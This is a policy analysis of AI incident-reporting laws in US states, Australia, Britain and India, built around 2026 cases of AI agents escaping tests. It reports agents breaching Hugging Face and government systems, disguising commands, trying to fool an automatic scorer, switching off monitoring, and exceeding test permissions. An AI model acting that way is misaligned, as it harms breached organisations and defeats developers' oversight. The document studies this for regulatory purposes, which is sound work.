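The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the property threshold at $1 billion, not the $1 million that Capitol News Illinois reported. The cost of cleaning up after an ordinary corporate break-in might reach $1 million but would hardly ever reach $1 billion.

An agent can therefore break into a company, read its files and copy its passwords without this counting as a critical safety incident, unless it also deceives its developer in the way the laws describe. The laws also have no equivalent of the EU's category for infringements of fundamental rights or the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

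The loss-of-control category also excludes losses of control that injure no one. California counts 80 or more losses of control against OpenAI, but the company had to report only those that injured someone or met every part of the deception category.

California's law defines "critical safety incident" more broadly in its chapter on whistleblowers, where the term also covers theft of model weights that only damages property. The chapter protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, so it could protect staff who guard against thefts that their company does not have to report. Protected employees can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the reporting law. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's amended Act has none.

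### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred |
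| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Contents | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same | Same |
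| Public access to the report | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt | Exempt |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| First anonymised summary due | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

SB 53 does not name a start date, but ordinary California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, so it should have taken effect on 1 January 2026. Illinois held a signing event for its law on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents first compromised Hugging Face's live systems, but its reporting duty does not begin until 2027. Illinois developers have another year after that before they must publish a safety framework and submit to annual independent audits.

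The event that starts the clock matters more than whether the deadline is 15 days or 72 hours. In December 2025, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explained that New York legislators had insisted on 72 hours and on a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. California's law requires a report only after a definite discovery. Some news accounts leave out New York's reasonable-belief test, which is there to prevent companies from finishing their investigations before the clock starts. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), for example, gives the deadline as 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, which might suggest that companies can wait.

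In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August and emailed Services Australia 29 days later. If the incident had qualified as a critical safety incident, New York's rule would have required a report by 15 August and California's by 27 August, both before that email. But neither law would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, because both require a report only to a state office.

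The maximum fine for one missed report doesn't depend on a large developer's revenue, while the EU's maximum rises with worldwide turnover. A developer that considered only the fines would worry much more about the EU than about California. Only each state's attorney general can sue for the state penalties under these laws, so an organisation that an agent had broken into could not.

### How little a report has to contain

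The required "short and plain statement" can be a single paragraph. It does not have to identify the victim, explain the root cause or describe what the developer has done to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must send regular updates and a final report. The US laws do not explicitly require a developer to correct an honest mistake in its first report, such as the one OpenAI made about the Medicare credentials.

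New York could soon require developers to report more, because the amended Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information", without going back to the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but not to the definition of an incident. California's legislature would probably have to amend the law for it to clearly cover a case like the Hugging Face breach.

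Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could let officials know that a company is testing a dangerous model before anything goes wrong. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report on assessments can backfire if the law doesn't also set a minimum standard for them, because a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing less. They are also puzzled that some states restrict the sharing of this information. California and Illinois let officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but their laws, unlike New York's, do not list the internal-use summaries among the documents officials may pass on.

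Members of the public can also file reports in all three states, though officials do not have to review them. Hugging Face could itself have reported the breach to California, and so could the researchers who found the agents' posts on the German wiki.

From 2027, New York and Illinois will require large developers to name three people whom the state and other government bodies can contact with questions. In an emergency, these contacts could be more useful than the report itself, because officials who learn of an incident from someone other than the developer may not know whom to call there. In the Medicare case, Services Australia had OpenAI's email but still took 12 days to ask for details.

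### Did the Hugging Face breach have to be reported?

The breach caused no known injuries, and its financial cost appears to have been limited, so the only category that could apply is deception of the developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena applied each part of that category's test to the breach. They concluded that whether it met each part was uncertain and that reporting was arguably not required. Outside investigators and OpenAI have since published much more about what the agents did, which clarifies some parts of the test more than others.

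**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and apparently tried to pass a test with stolen answers. This might count as deception, or the agents might simply have used every available means to finish a task. In August, METR and Redwood Research found that agents had disguised the commands they ran and looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, which makes the innocent explanation less likely.

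OpenAI could reply that the disguised commands were small experiments and easy to spot. But for an incident to count, the law requires that the model used deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and this wording does not clearly require the attempt to succeed. Developers also use scorers to check their models' work, so trying to fool one looks much like trying to subvert monitoring.

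California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since alleged in court that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to OpenAI's report in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That report doesn't settle the question for the Hugging Face breach, because it may concern different agents and a separate incident that fits the deception category better.

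The definition covers only behaviour that occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer that deliberately tests whether a model will deceive it does not have to report every positive result. ExploitGym, the test in this case, was meant to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena think this part of the definition is arguably met, because the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI could argue that a model told to exploit software will naturally exploit the software around it. That argument would explain the escape better than the disguised commands, which the test did not require.

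Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest part to satisfy. They accept that an agent with strong hacking skills can do more damage, but note that most improvements in a model's abilities have the same effect. An incident with no injuries and limited costs also seems far less severe than one that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion in property.

The best argument on the other side starts from the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition lists two relevant ways a model might cause a catastrophe, by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight and by escaping the developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The legal test is whether the model's conduct demonstrated a risk, so the small amount of actual damage should not be decisive. If agents like these had got into a bank or hospital network, the damage could have been far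 greater.

OpenAI's own description supports this reading. It called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents without proper safeguards can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Having said this publicly, OpenAI would find it awkward to tell a court that the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk.

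But a court could agree with Arnold and Llerena. The law does not specify the baseline for "increased." If the baseline is the risk OpenAI already knew its models posed, the breach may have revealed a security failure more than a new danger. The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is also very high, and a judge might want evidence that this model could plausibly have reached it.

The case for reporting was much stronger at the end of August than in July, when Arnold and Llerena wrote. A cautious developer would have filed even if the law did not clearly require it, since the report is short, confidential and easy to write, while failing to file can cost $1 million.

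If the duty did apply, the deadline depends on what OpenAI discovered and when. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August. It could argue that it did not discover a *critical safety incident* until the investigators documented the deception on 26 August, which would move the deadline to 10 September. When OpenAI first became aware of the problem is also in dispute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report starts instead with an internal alert on 19 July.

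Arnold and Llerena point out a more basic problem with the definition. Often nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception, or signals a greater risk, without information that only a report or an investigation would provide. They propose that developers report incidents that reveal something unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach would easily meet this test.

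Most of the other incidents of 2026 fit the current definition even less well. Anthropic's models reached the internet because a contractor had left the connection open, so they could leave the test without deceiving Anthropic. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had given the agent internet access, and the agent bypassed the Australian government's controls rather than OpenAI's.

### Has anyone filed a report in California?

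Neither California nor any developer is known to have confirmed that a report was filed under SB 53. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, so journalists cannot use such requests to find out whether one exists. Officials may share a report with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but they have no duty to tell the public about individual cases.

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying Politico's reporting, quotes Bonta as saying in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". This suggests that his staff were following the case in July. It does not show that OpenAI filed a report, because his staff could have called OpenAI after reading the news. A report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services rather than Bonta.

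The lawsuit is only weak evidence. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. OpenAI may have filed on time, or the state's lawyers may have doubted that the breach met the definition. They may also have preferred the older laws because SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and contains little about how a court could make a company change its testing.

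The first anonymised summary from the Office of Emergency Services, due from 1 January 2027, may help show whether anyone reported a critical safety incident in 2026. If it lists none, either no developer reported one or officials had not yet reviewed the reports. A higher number would show that someone had filed a report, but the summary will not identify the company and must leave out anything that would compromise its trade secrets or cybersecurity. Readers might still guess which company it was, because few have had incidents on this scale.

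After the summer's incidents, OpenAI called for California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI describes these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This description fits the Hugging Face breach well and does not require anyone to be hurt. But the passage Engadget quotes concerns monitoring, which is only useful to the state if developers also have to report what they find.

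Legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, so the bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 must have been a different one. Engadget treats the two as the same bill and therefore calls the proposal a surprising reversal.

### What California's attorney general can demand

Bonta can investigate OpenAI without SB 53. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September and served the company with a subpoena later that month, as part of a wider inquiry into its security incidents. The state can use a subpoena to request emails, logs and internal assessments, which developers do not have to include in an SB 53 report. If the company refuses, the state can ask a court to order it to comply.

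Bonta also signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he and other officials approved the company's restructuring in 2025, Shopifreaks reports. The agreement included security commitments and required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If that committee did not properly review the models in the July test, the state might have a claim that does not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident.

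By the state's account, the subpoena has produced little new information so far. According to the complaint, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI handed over "self-serving blog posts", a little other public information, and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders about selected incidents. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the full scope of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations.

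OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and no court has decided who is right. The few dozen communications may be notices that OpenAI sent to organisations its agents had affected. OpenAI said in October that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. If the communications are those notices, the state received only some of them, and in redacted form.

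Now that the state has sued, its lawyers can also demand documents and question OpenAI's employees under oath, and a judge can settle disputes about redactions. Litigation takes time and may end in a settlement before much evidence becomes public, but it could reveal facts about the July breach that neither an SB 53 report nor a voluntary briefing would have covered. The risk of litigation also gives developers a reason to take a state's early questions seriously, since an incomplete answer can become an allegation.

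Other states also want answers about the breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that his office had joined a coalition of 15 states seeking them. The announcement states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the model was an unreleased prototype that escaped from an internal test. This mistake is easy to make, so developers should explain the difference between a release and an escape early on to officials who don't specialise in AI. Most of these states have no frontier AI law, so they would have to rely on general consumer protection law to force an answer.

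### What federal authorities can demand

There was no general federal reporting duty in August, when Senator Blunt Rochester wrote a letter about the Meta incident calling for Congress to create disclosure obligations for frontier model tests. The federal bodies that have since taken an interest in agent incidents can demand information after an incident, but they cannot penalise a developer simply for failing to report it to them.

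The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it. The commission may have added questions about the breach since.

The commission can order a company to produce documents, answer written questions and send employees to testify, and it can ask a federal court to enforce the order. It can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices. A developer that promised the public strict controls on its tests and did not have them could face a deception claim similar to California's. The commission would find it harder to punish a company that made no such promise and kept quiet.

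Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. A senator acting alone can write to a company and publish its reply, but cannot force it to answer. A committee or subcommittee can issue a subpoena if its rules allow it, and the Senate can ask a court to enforce the subpoena or hold a witness in contempt. Congress cannot fine a developer for the incident. Its main advantage over the commission is that it can question executives in public and then change the law. The Australian committee that questioned Jason Kwon could also recommend changes to the law.

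The FBI and federal prosecutors have stronger powers if they suspect a crime, including search warrants and grand jury subpoenas. They knew about the Hugging Face intrusion early because the victim reported it. A developer deciding whether to brief them voluntarily is therefore partly deciding whether they hear its account or the victim's first.

In the other main American case, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed US government websites. DiMolfetta reported that the agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. The three incidents probably differ in seriousness. The Census Bureau and the commission publish large amounts of data, so the agents' access may have been harmless, but the Education Department's security team has to deal with an attempted hack even if it fails.

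No state law clearly required OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody was injured, and trying to get past the Education Department's controls does not in itself deceive OpenAI. No general federal rule set a deadline for telling the agencies or specified which office to notify first. OpenAI made its disclosure at about the same time as the Australian government announced the Medicare breach, when OpenAI was under heavy pressure to explain what else its agents had done. The three agencies can check their own logs and ask OpenAI for its records, but none of them regulates AI developers as such. To get more than OpenAI offers, they will probably need help from the FBI or the Justice Department.

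### Could federal rules replace the state duties?

In December 2025, a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws. Government Technology reports that states risk losing federal broadband money if they do not comply. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and the threat did not stop New York from amending its law three months later or Illinois from passing a new one in the summer.

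Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. According to Engadget, OpenAI hinted in its post about SB 53 that Congress had not offered a federal framework and that the states were laying the foundation for one. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September does not relieve them of any duty under state law.

The state laws also allow a gentler transition to federal standards. Each lets officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and the state will treat this as compliance with its own law. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates the state law.

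Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. In New York, a developer that reports to a federal authority must send the state a copy at the same time. California has no such condition, so its officials might not learn of incidents that developers report only to the federal government.

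## What do Australia, the United Kingdom and Asian governments expect?

Australia plans to make frontier developers report agent incidents, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. The United Kingdom does not require such reports, and its AI Security Institute tests advanced models without legal power over the companies that make them. India requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours, but in practice the duty falls on whoever owns the computers that an agent entered. India's cyber agency has only asked developers to come forward.

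### What the Australian review examined

On 24 September, the day Albanese announced the Medicare breach, his government published the terms of a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required the reviewers to assess whether Australia's laws, division of responsibilities and information sharing could cope with a cyber incident involving AI. They were to recommend what should be reported and through which channels, how agencies should alert one another, and what AI companies should have to tell the government. They also had to consider whether existing offences and penalties deter such incidents, and how to strengthen government networks.

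The review was therefore mainly about the government's own preparedness. Its terms did not ask for a finding on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Services Australia, which ran the vulnerable portal, took part. Its staff knew the facts best, but they had a reason to prefer recommendations about the future to criticism of what they had done in September.

Outsiders cannot tell whether this affected the result, because on 10 November the government published only the recommendations, not the findings. Albanese suggested that the government withheld the findings for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Marles said the unpublished report made clear that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)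 reports that the reviewers also recommended stronger baseline defences and fewer government systems that can be reached from the internet. Good protections can still need improvement, but it is hard to know how much without the findings.

Several of the 18 recommendations are for the public service, such as AI training for staff. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans should also consider how AI could change the hazards they plan for, and report back by the end of 2026. The three recommendations that matter most to developers cover mandatory reporting, protection for people who report, and criminal law.

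### What was recommended, what was announced and what is law

News reports often confused a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting with a recommendation to introduce it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the reviewers as writing that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* quotes Albanese as telling reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", wording that leaves out "consider".

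However, the government committed to mandatory reporting in a separate announcement the same day. So Albanese was right about where policy is heading, but the commitment came from the government and goes further than the reviewers did.

The proposed criminal offence is much less certain. The government accepted a recommendation that officials consider options for reforming the criminal law, including a new offence. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* incorrectly lists the creation of an offence among the accepted recommendations.

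None of this is law yet. According to EconoTimes, the review created no duty and set no start date. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) describes the regulator as already established and companies as already required to report, but both measures still depend on legislation. The government plans to introduce that legislation in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Reuters.

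The new duties would form part of the Australian Standards for AI, a framework already promised in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. Albanese said these standards were due by the end of 2026 and would set out a proper way to notify the government of incidents, according to Head Topics. If they appear on time, developers will know what the government wants well before a regulator can penalise them. The same legislation is supposed to cover copyright and renewable energy for data centres. Both are contentious, so a dispute over either could delay incident reporting.

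The government's plan for a regulator that can impose penalties is a considerable change in policy. Less than a year earlier, in December 2025, Australia's National AI Plan dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and relied on existing laws instead, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The National AI Plan gave the new AI Safety Institute A$30 million and an advisory role without statutory powers.

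### The six planned duties

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out what frontier AI companies would have to do:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly;
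- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The words "development and deployment" matter because a law limited to released models would not have covered the experimental model in the Medicare case. But they describe the duty to maintain security controls. The announcement does not specify whether the notification duty also covers internal tests, and the bill will have to specify this. Bot Mutiny reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws.

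The duties would apply to frontier companies that wish to operate in Australia. OpenAI has customers there and would presumably qualify. A developer with no Australian business might have no duty to report, even if its agent broke into an Australian server. Piper Alderman also lists the definition of a frontier AI company as an open question. The definition could depend on computing power, as in the American state laws, or on a model's abilities or the company's revenue.

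Another gap is who must be notified. OpenAI's email to Services Australia's public inbox did literally notify the Australian government. To prevent a repeat, the law would have to name an office, preferably one with staff on duty at night. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the new regulator as the recipient, while Piper Alderman's summary mentions only the government. A regulator is a sensible recipient for a formal incident report, but if an intruder's route is still open, the Signals Directorate can do more in response to the first call.

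The announced duty also does not mention telling the organisation whose systems an agent has entered. If the victim were a private hospital or a state agency, the developer could meet the duty by notifying the federal government and rely on officials to warn the victim. Federal officials were slow to alert one another about the Medicare breach, and a hospital might wait just as long for a warning.

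*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists the main choices a government has to make. They include who submits and receives reports, which incidents count, how close to actual harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, and what happens afterwards. Australia has decided that frontier developers will have to submit reports, but it has announced little about the other choices.

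### How fast is "rapidly"?

Time-bound reporting needs a fixed period and an event that starts it, and the Australian government has set neither. Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said he wanted to make sure reporting "occurs immediately", according to White. Parliament's joint committee on AI, which had questioned Jason Kwon in October, recommended clear deadlines in its final report, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

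Burke also justified haste by saying that the time between a vulnerability's detection and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, Head Topics reports. If his figure is even roughly right, a deadline of several days would be too slow to protect a system with an open flaw. It could still suit a report to a regulator, provided the developer has already warned the system's owner.

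Deciding which events developers should report is harder. The reviewers wanted the government to consider reporting of "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. Misaligned behaviour includes much that affects nobody, such as a model cheating on a test inside a sealed laboratory. Developers see this often, and a regulator that received every example would struggle to find the serious ones. But if the law covered only completed intrusions, the agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which came just before the Medicare breach, would go unreported.

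The recommendations would require developers to report agentic cyber incidents, such as a successful break-in, and at least some misaligned behaviour. For near misses, such as a failed break-in, the reviewers asked the government to explore ways to support prompt reporting, including legal protection for the people who report.

### Protection for companies that report

Australia already restricts how authorities can use certain information about cyber incidents against the company that reported it. The reviewers recommended exploring similar "limited use" protections for disclosures by AI developers and others.

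If a developer reports that its agent has entered a government portal, the authorities could use the report to fix the flaw and warn other agencies. A regulator could not base a penalty on the report, but it could still investigate the incident independently and penalise the company on the evidence it found.

Piper Alderman's two articles indicate that the parliamentary committee widened its proposal during the autumn. In its 12 October letter to the prime minister, the committee proposed protecting information that companies disclose voluntarily. In its final report, it also proposed protecting information that companies must give certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity. The wider protection follows from making reports compulsory, because a company that must report can no longer protect itself by staying silent.

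Protection's main benefit is to weaken the incentive to leave old logs unsearched or have lawyers go over a first notice for weeks. But a company might put every damaging fact into its report and then claim that the regulator can't use any of them. The committee's answer is the independent investigation, but in most of the 2026 cases the developer held the only full record of what its agents did. A regulator would need the power to demand the original logs even if the report had already summarised them, because otherwise limited use could come close to immunity.

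Head Topics reports that companies are expected to receive some protection if they report on time. That condition matters because a law that protected a report as late as OpenAI's Medicare email as fully as a prompt one would give developers no reason to hurry. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement of the six duties did not mention limited use, although the government has accepted the recommendation to explore it.

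### Should failing to prevent harm be a crime?

The reviewers asked the Attorney-General's Department to work with the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs to consider criminal law reform. One option is to introduce criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which might apply to a company that deliberately hid an incident it had to report. Another is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a model engages in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The government could adopt either option or both.

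Under the "failure to prevent" offence, as the reviewers describe it, prosecutors would apparently not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the intrusion. This would remove the main difficulty with prosecuting a developer for ordinary hacking offences when its agent did something nobody had requested. Burke compared this to a gun accident and said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

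The Australian government does not expect OpenAI to face criminal penalties for the Medicare incident. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics writes that the agent broke no current law, but the police's answer shows only that they had not investigated.

The published wording of Australia's proposed criminal offence refers to companies and does not mention prison. Whether penalties would reach directors or senior officers is still open, according to Piper Alderman. Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* argues that a threat to imprison AI executives could discourage companies from approving data centres in Australia. The government wants those companies to come, and the reviewers recommended encouraging them to do research, training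 and safety work there.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that the people in charge of AI companies must be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". If he is right, an offence that only a company can commit would achieve little, since a court cannot imprison a company and would mostly have to fine it. Such an offence would still have some use, because a convicted company would suffer damage to its reputation and might lose government contracts. The version of the law that would satisfy Walsh is also the one most likely to worry investors.

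Fear of prosecution is a more serious problem for incident reporting, because it gives a developer a reason to say less. Limited-use protection could help, but the committee's proposal, as Piper Alderman describes it, concerns penalties from regulators. The government would have to decide whether it also applies to prosecutors. If it does not, a developer's lawyers may want to check every sentence of a notice, which could delay it when it should go out within hours.

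"Reasonable steps" is also vague because the industry still has few agreed standards for containing agents. The six duties could make the term more definite. A company that had followed its published safety framework and let outsiders evaluate its models would have good evidence that it had taken reasonable steps. A court would also have to decide what counts as harmful conduct. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so a similar future incident might not qualify.

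### The planned regulator

The regulator would enforce the six duties and could impose "significant penalties", though the government has not said how large. Australia's AI Safety Institute would independently assess models and supply technical expertise. Separating the two roles may encourage developers to talk more freely, because the institute's technical staff can't fine them, but developers will want to know whether the institute shares what they say with the regulator.

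Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, questioned whether there are enough capable people to test models and investigate incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" he asked, according to Information Age. Anna-Maria Arabia, head of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supports the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, for example by attracting the computing facilities that train models.

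Her argument is more convincing for routine oversight than for incident reporting. Evaluators can learn more about a company's daily practice if they work near its staff and machines. A duty to report depends more on whether the company does business in Australia and has something to lose there. The parliamentary committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities. It suggests that companies training their models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

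Australia's institute already has an agreement with the British one to share what they learn about models' abilities, research new risks and develop good testing practice, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. The agreement could help Australian officials understand a model that British staff have already tested, but it does not replace a notice from the developer.

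### What Britain's institute can and cannot do

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models that developers let it examine. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but stresses that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if the institute considers a model less safe than its developer does.

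After an incident, the institute can help ministers to interpret the agent's behaviour, but it cannot order the developer to hand over logs.

Other British authorities may have stronger powers over particular parts of an incident. If an agent exposes personal data, data protection law normally gives the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours to tell the regulator. This duty would mostly fall on the company the agent broke into, and it would not apply to an intrusion like the Medicare one, in which the agent read statistics and internal files.

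The committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic on 13 October, then from current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the companies said they would not release unsafe models, but each applies its own safety thresholds and judges whether it meets them. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that can discourage staff from speaking up. Where no law requires a company to report an incident, an employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities, so weak whistleblower protection does more damage in Britain than in a country with a reporting duty.

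### When the institute's own test went wrong

On 4 August, the institute had to disclose an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model had permission to be online but did more than the test allowed, so this was not an escape like the one in the Hugging Face case.

In most of the 2026 cases, the authorities had to wait for the developer to tell them what had happened. In this case, a public body was running the test and was in the best position to learn of the incident first. Britain has no frontier AI law to specify whom that body should notify or how quickly.

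The institute also had reasons to keep quiet, because it depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models and a public report could embarrass both the developer and the institute. It published anyway, which is some evidence that a body without regulatory powers can be open about its mistakes. But it was reporting on its own test, so readers must rely largely on its judgement of what went wrong and how serious it was.

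This is a good argument for the committee's proposal to create a regulator separate from the institute. A separate regulator could investigate an incident in a government test without investigating itself, and it would not need to stay on good terms with developers to get access to their models.

Australia may face the same problem. Its government plans to put the reporting duty on frontier companies and have its AI Safety Institute assess their models. If an agent misbehaved during such an assessment, the company might have to report an event that only the institute had seen. The law could avoid this by requiring whoever runs a test, including public bodies and contractors like Irregular, to report any incidents that occur during it.

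### Is a British bill coming?

Britain has no frontier AI law, but the Commons committee is urging the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Its report identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses. The proposed regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and stop or suspend a model's deployment. The committee also wants safeguards to apply during development. This would bring internal tests within the law, although the bill would still have to define a reportable incident.

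The UK is also discussing a general cyber security measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would compare the bill with the evidence it heard, including evidence on how companies report incidents. A month later, it still counted mandatory incident reporting among the gaps, so it evidently did not think the bill would be enough.

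In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had also listed uncertain legal liability and the limits on what regulators can do among the problems with existing protections. Parliamentary committees can recommend laws, but usually only the government can get a bill of this size through Parliament.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has so far asked for cooperation. On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted countries to agree on four principles, including that developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the institute will publish details of proposed international standards.

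A developer can legally ignore these requests, but doing so would be unwise because the same government will decide whether to introduce a bill. The prime minister had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to Altman. The largest developers therefore have direct contact with his office, which could help if they have an incident to report. A smaller company would probably have to start with the institute or the national cyber agency.

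### India's six-hour rule

The best-documented Asian incidents of 2026 happened in India, where a general rule requires organisations to report cyber incidents to CERT-In, the national cyber agency, within six hours. The shortest deadline in the American state laws is 24 hours, for imminent danger to life. But India's six hours start only when an organisation notices the intrusion, and none of the Indian victims had noticed.

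If a developer's warning counts as noticing an incident, the recipient in India would have six hours to report something it had only just heard about. The developer should therefore include the dates, the affected systems and any accounts the agent used in its first message. It should also consider the time difference, because a message sent from San Francisco on Friday evening arrives in India on Saturday morning, when the right people may not be at work.

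It is less clear whether the six-hour rule could apply to a foreign developer that notices an incident in somebody else's systems. CERT-In seems to have thought more was needed, since its October advisory asked developers themselves to give notice. That request covers any contact with a real system, harmful or not, so it is broader than many legal definitions of an incident. Unlike Australia's announced duty, it names both CERT-In and the affected organisation as recipients. Its weakness is that it asks for notice "promptly" without setting a deadline in hours.

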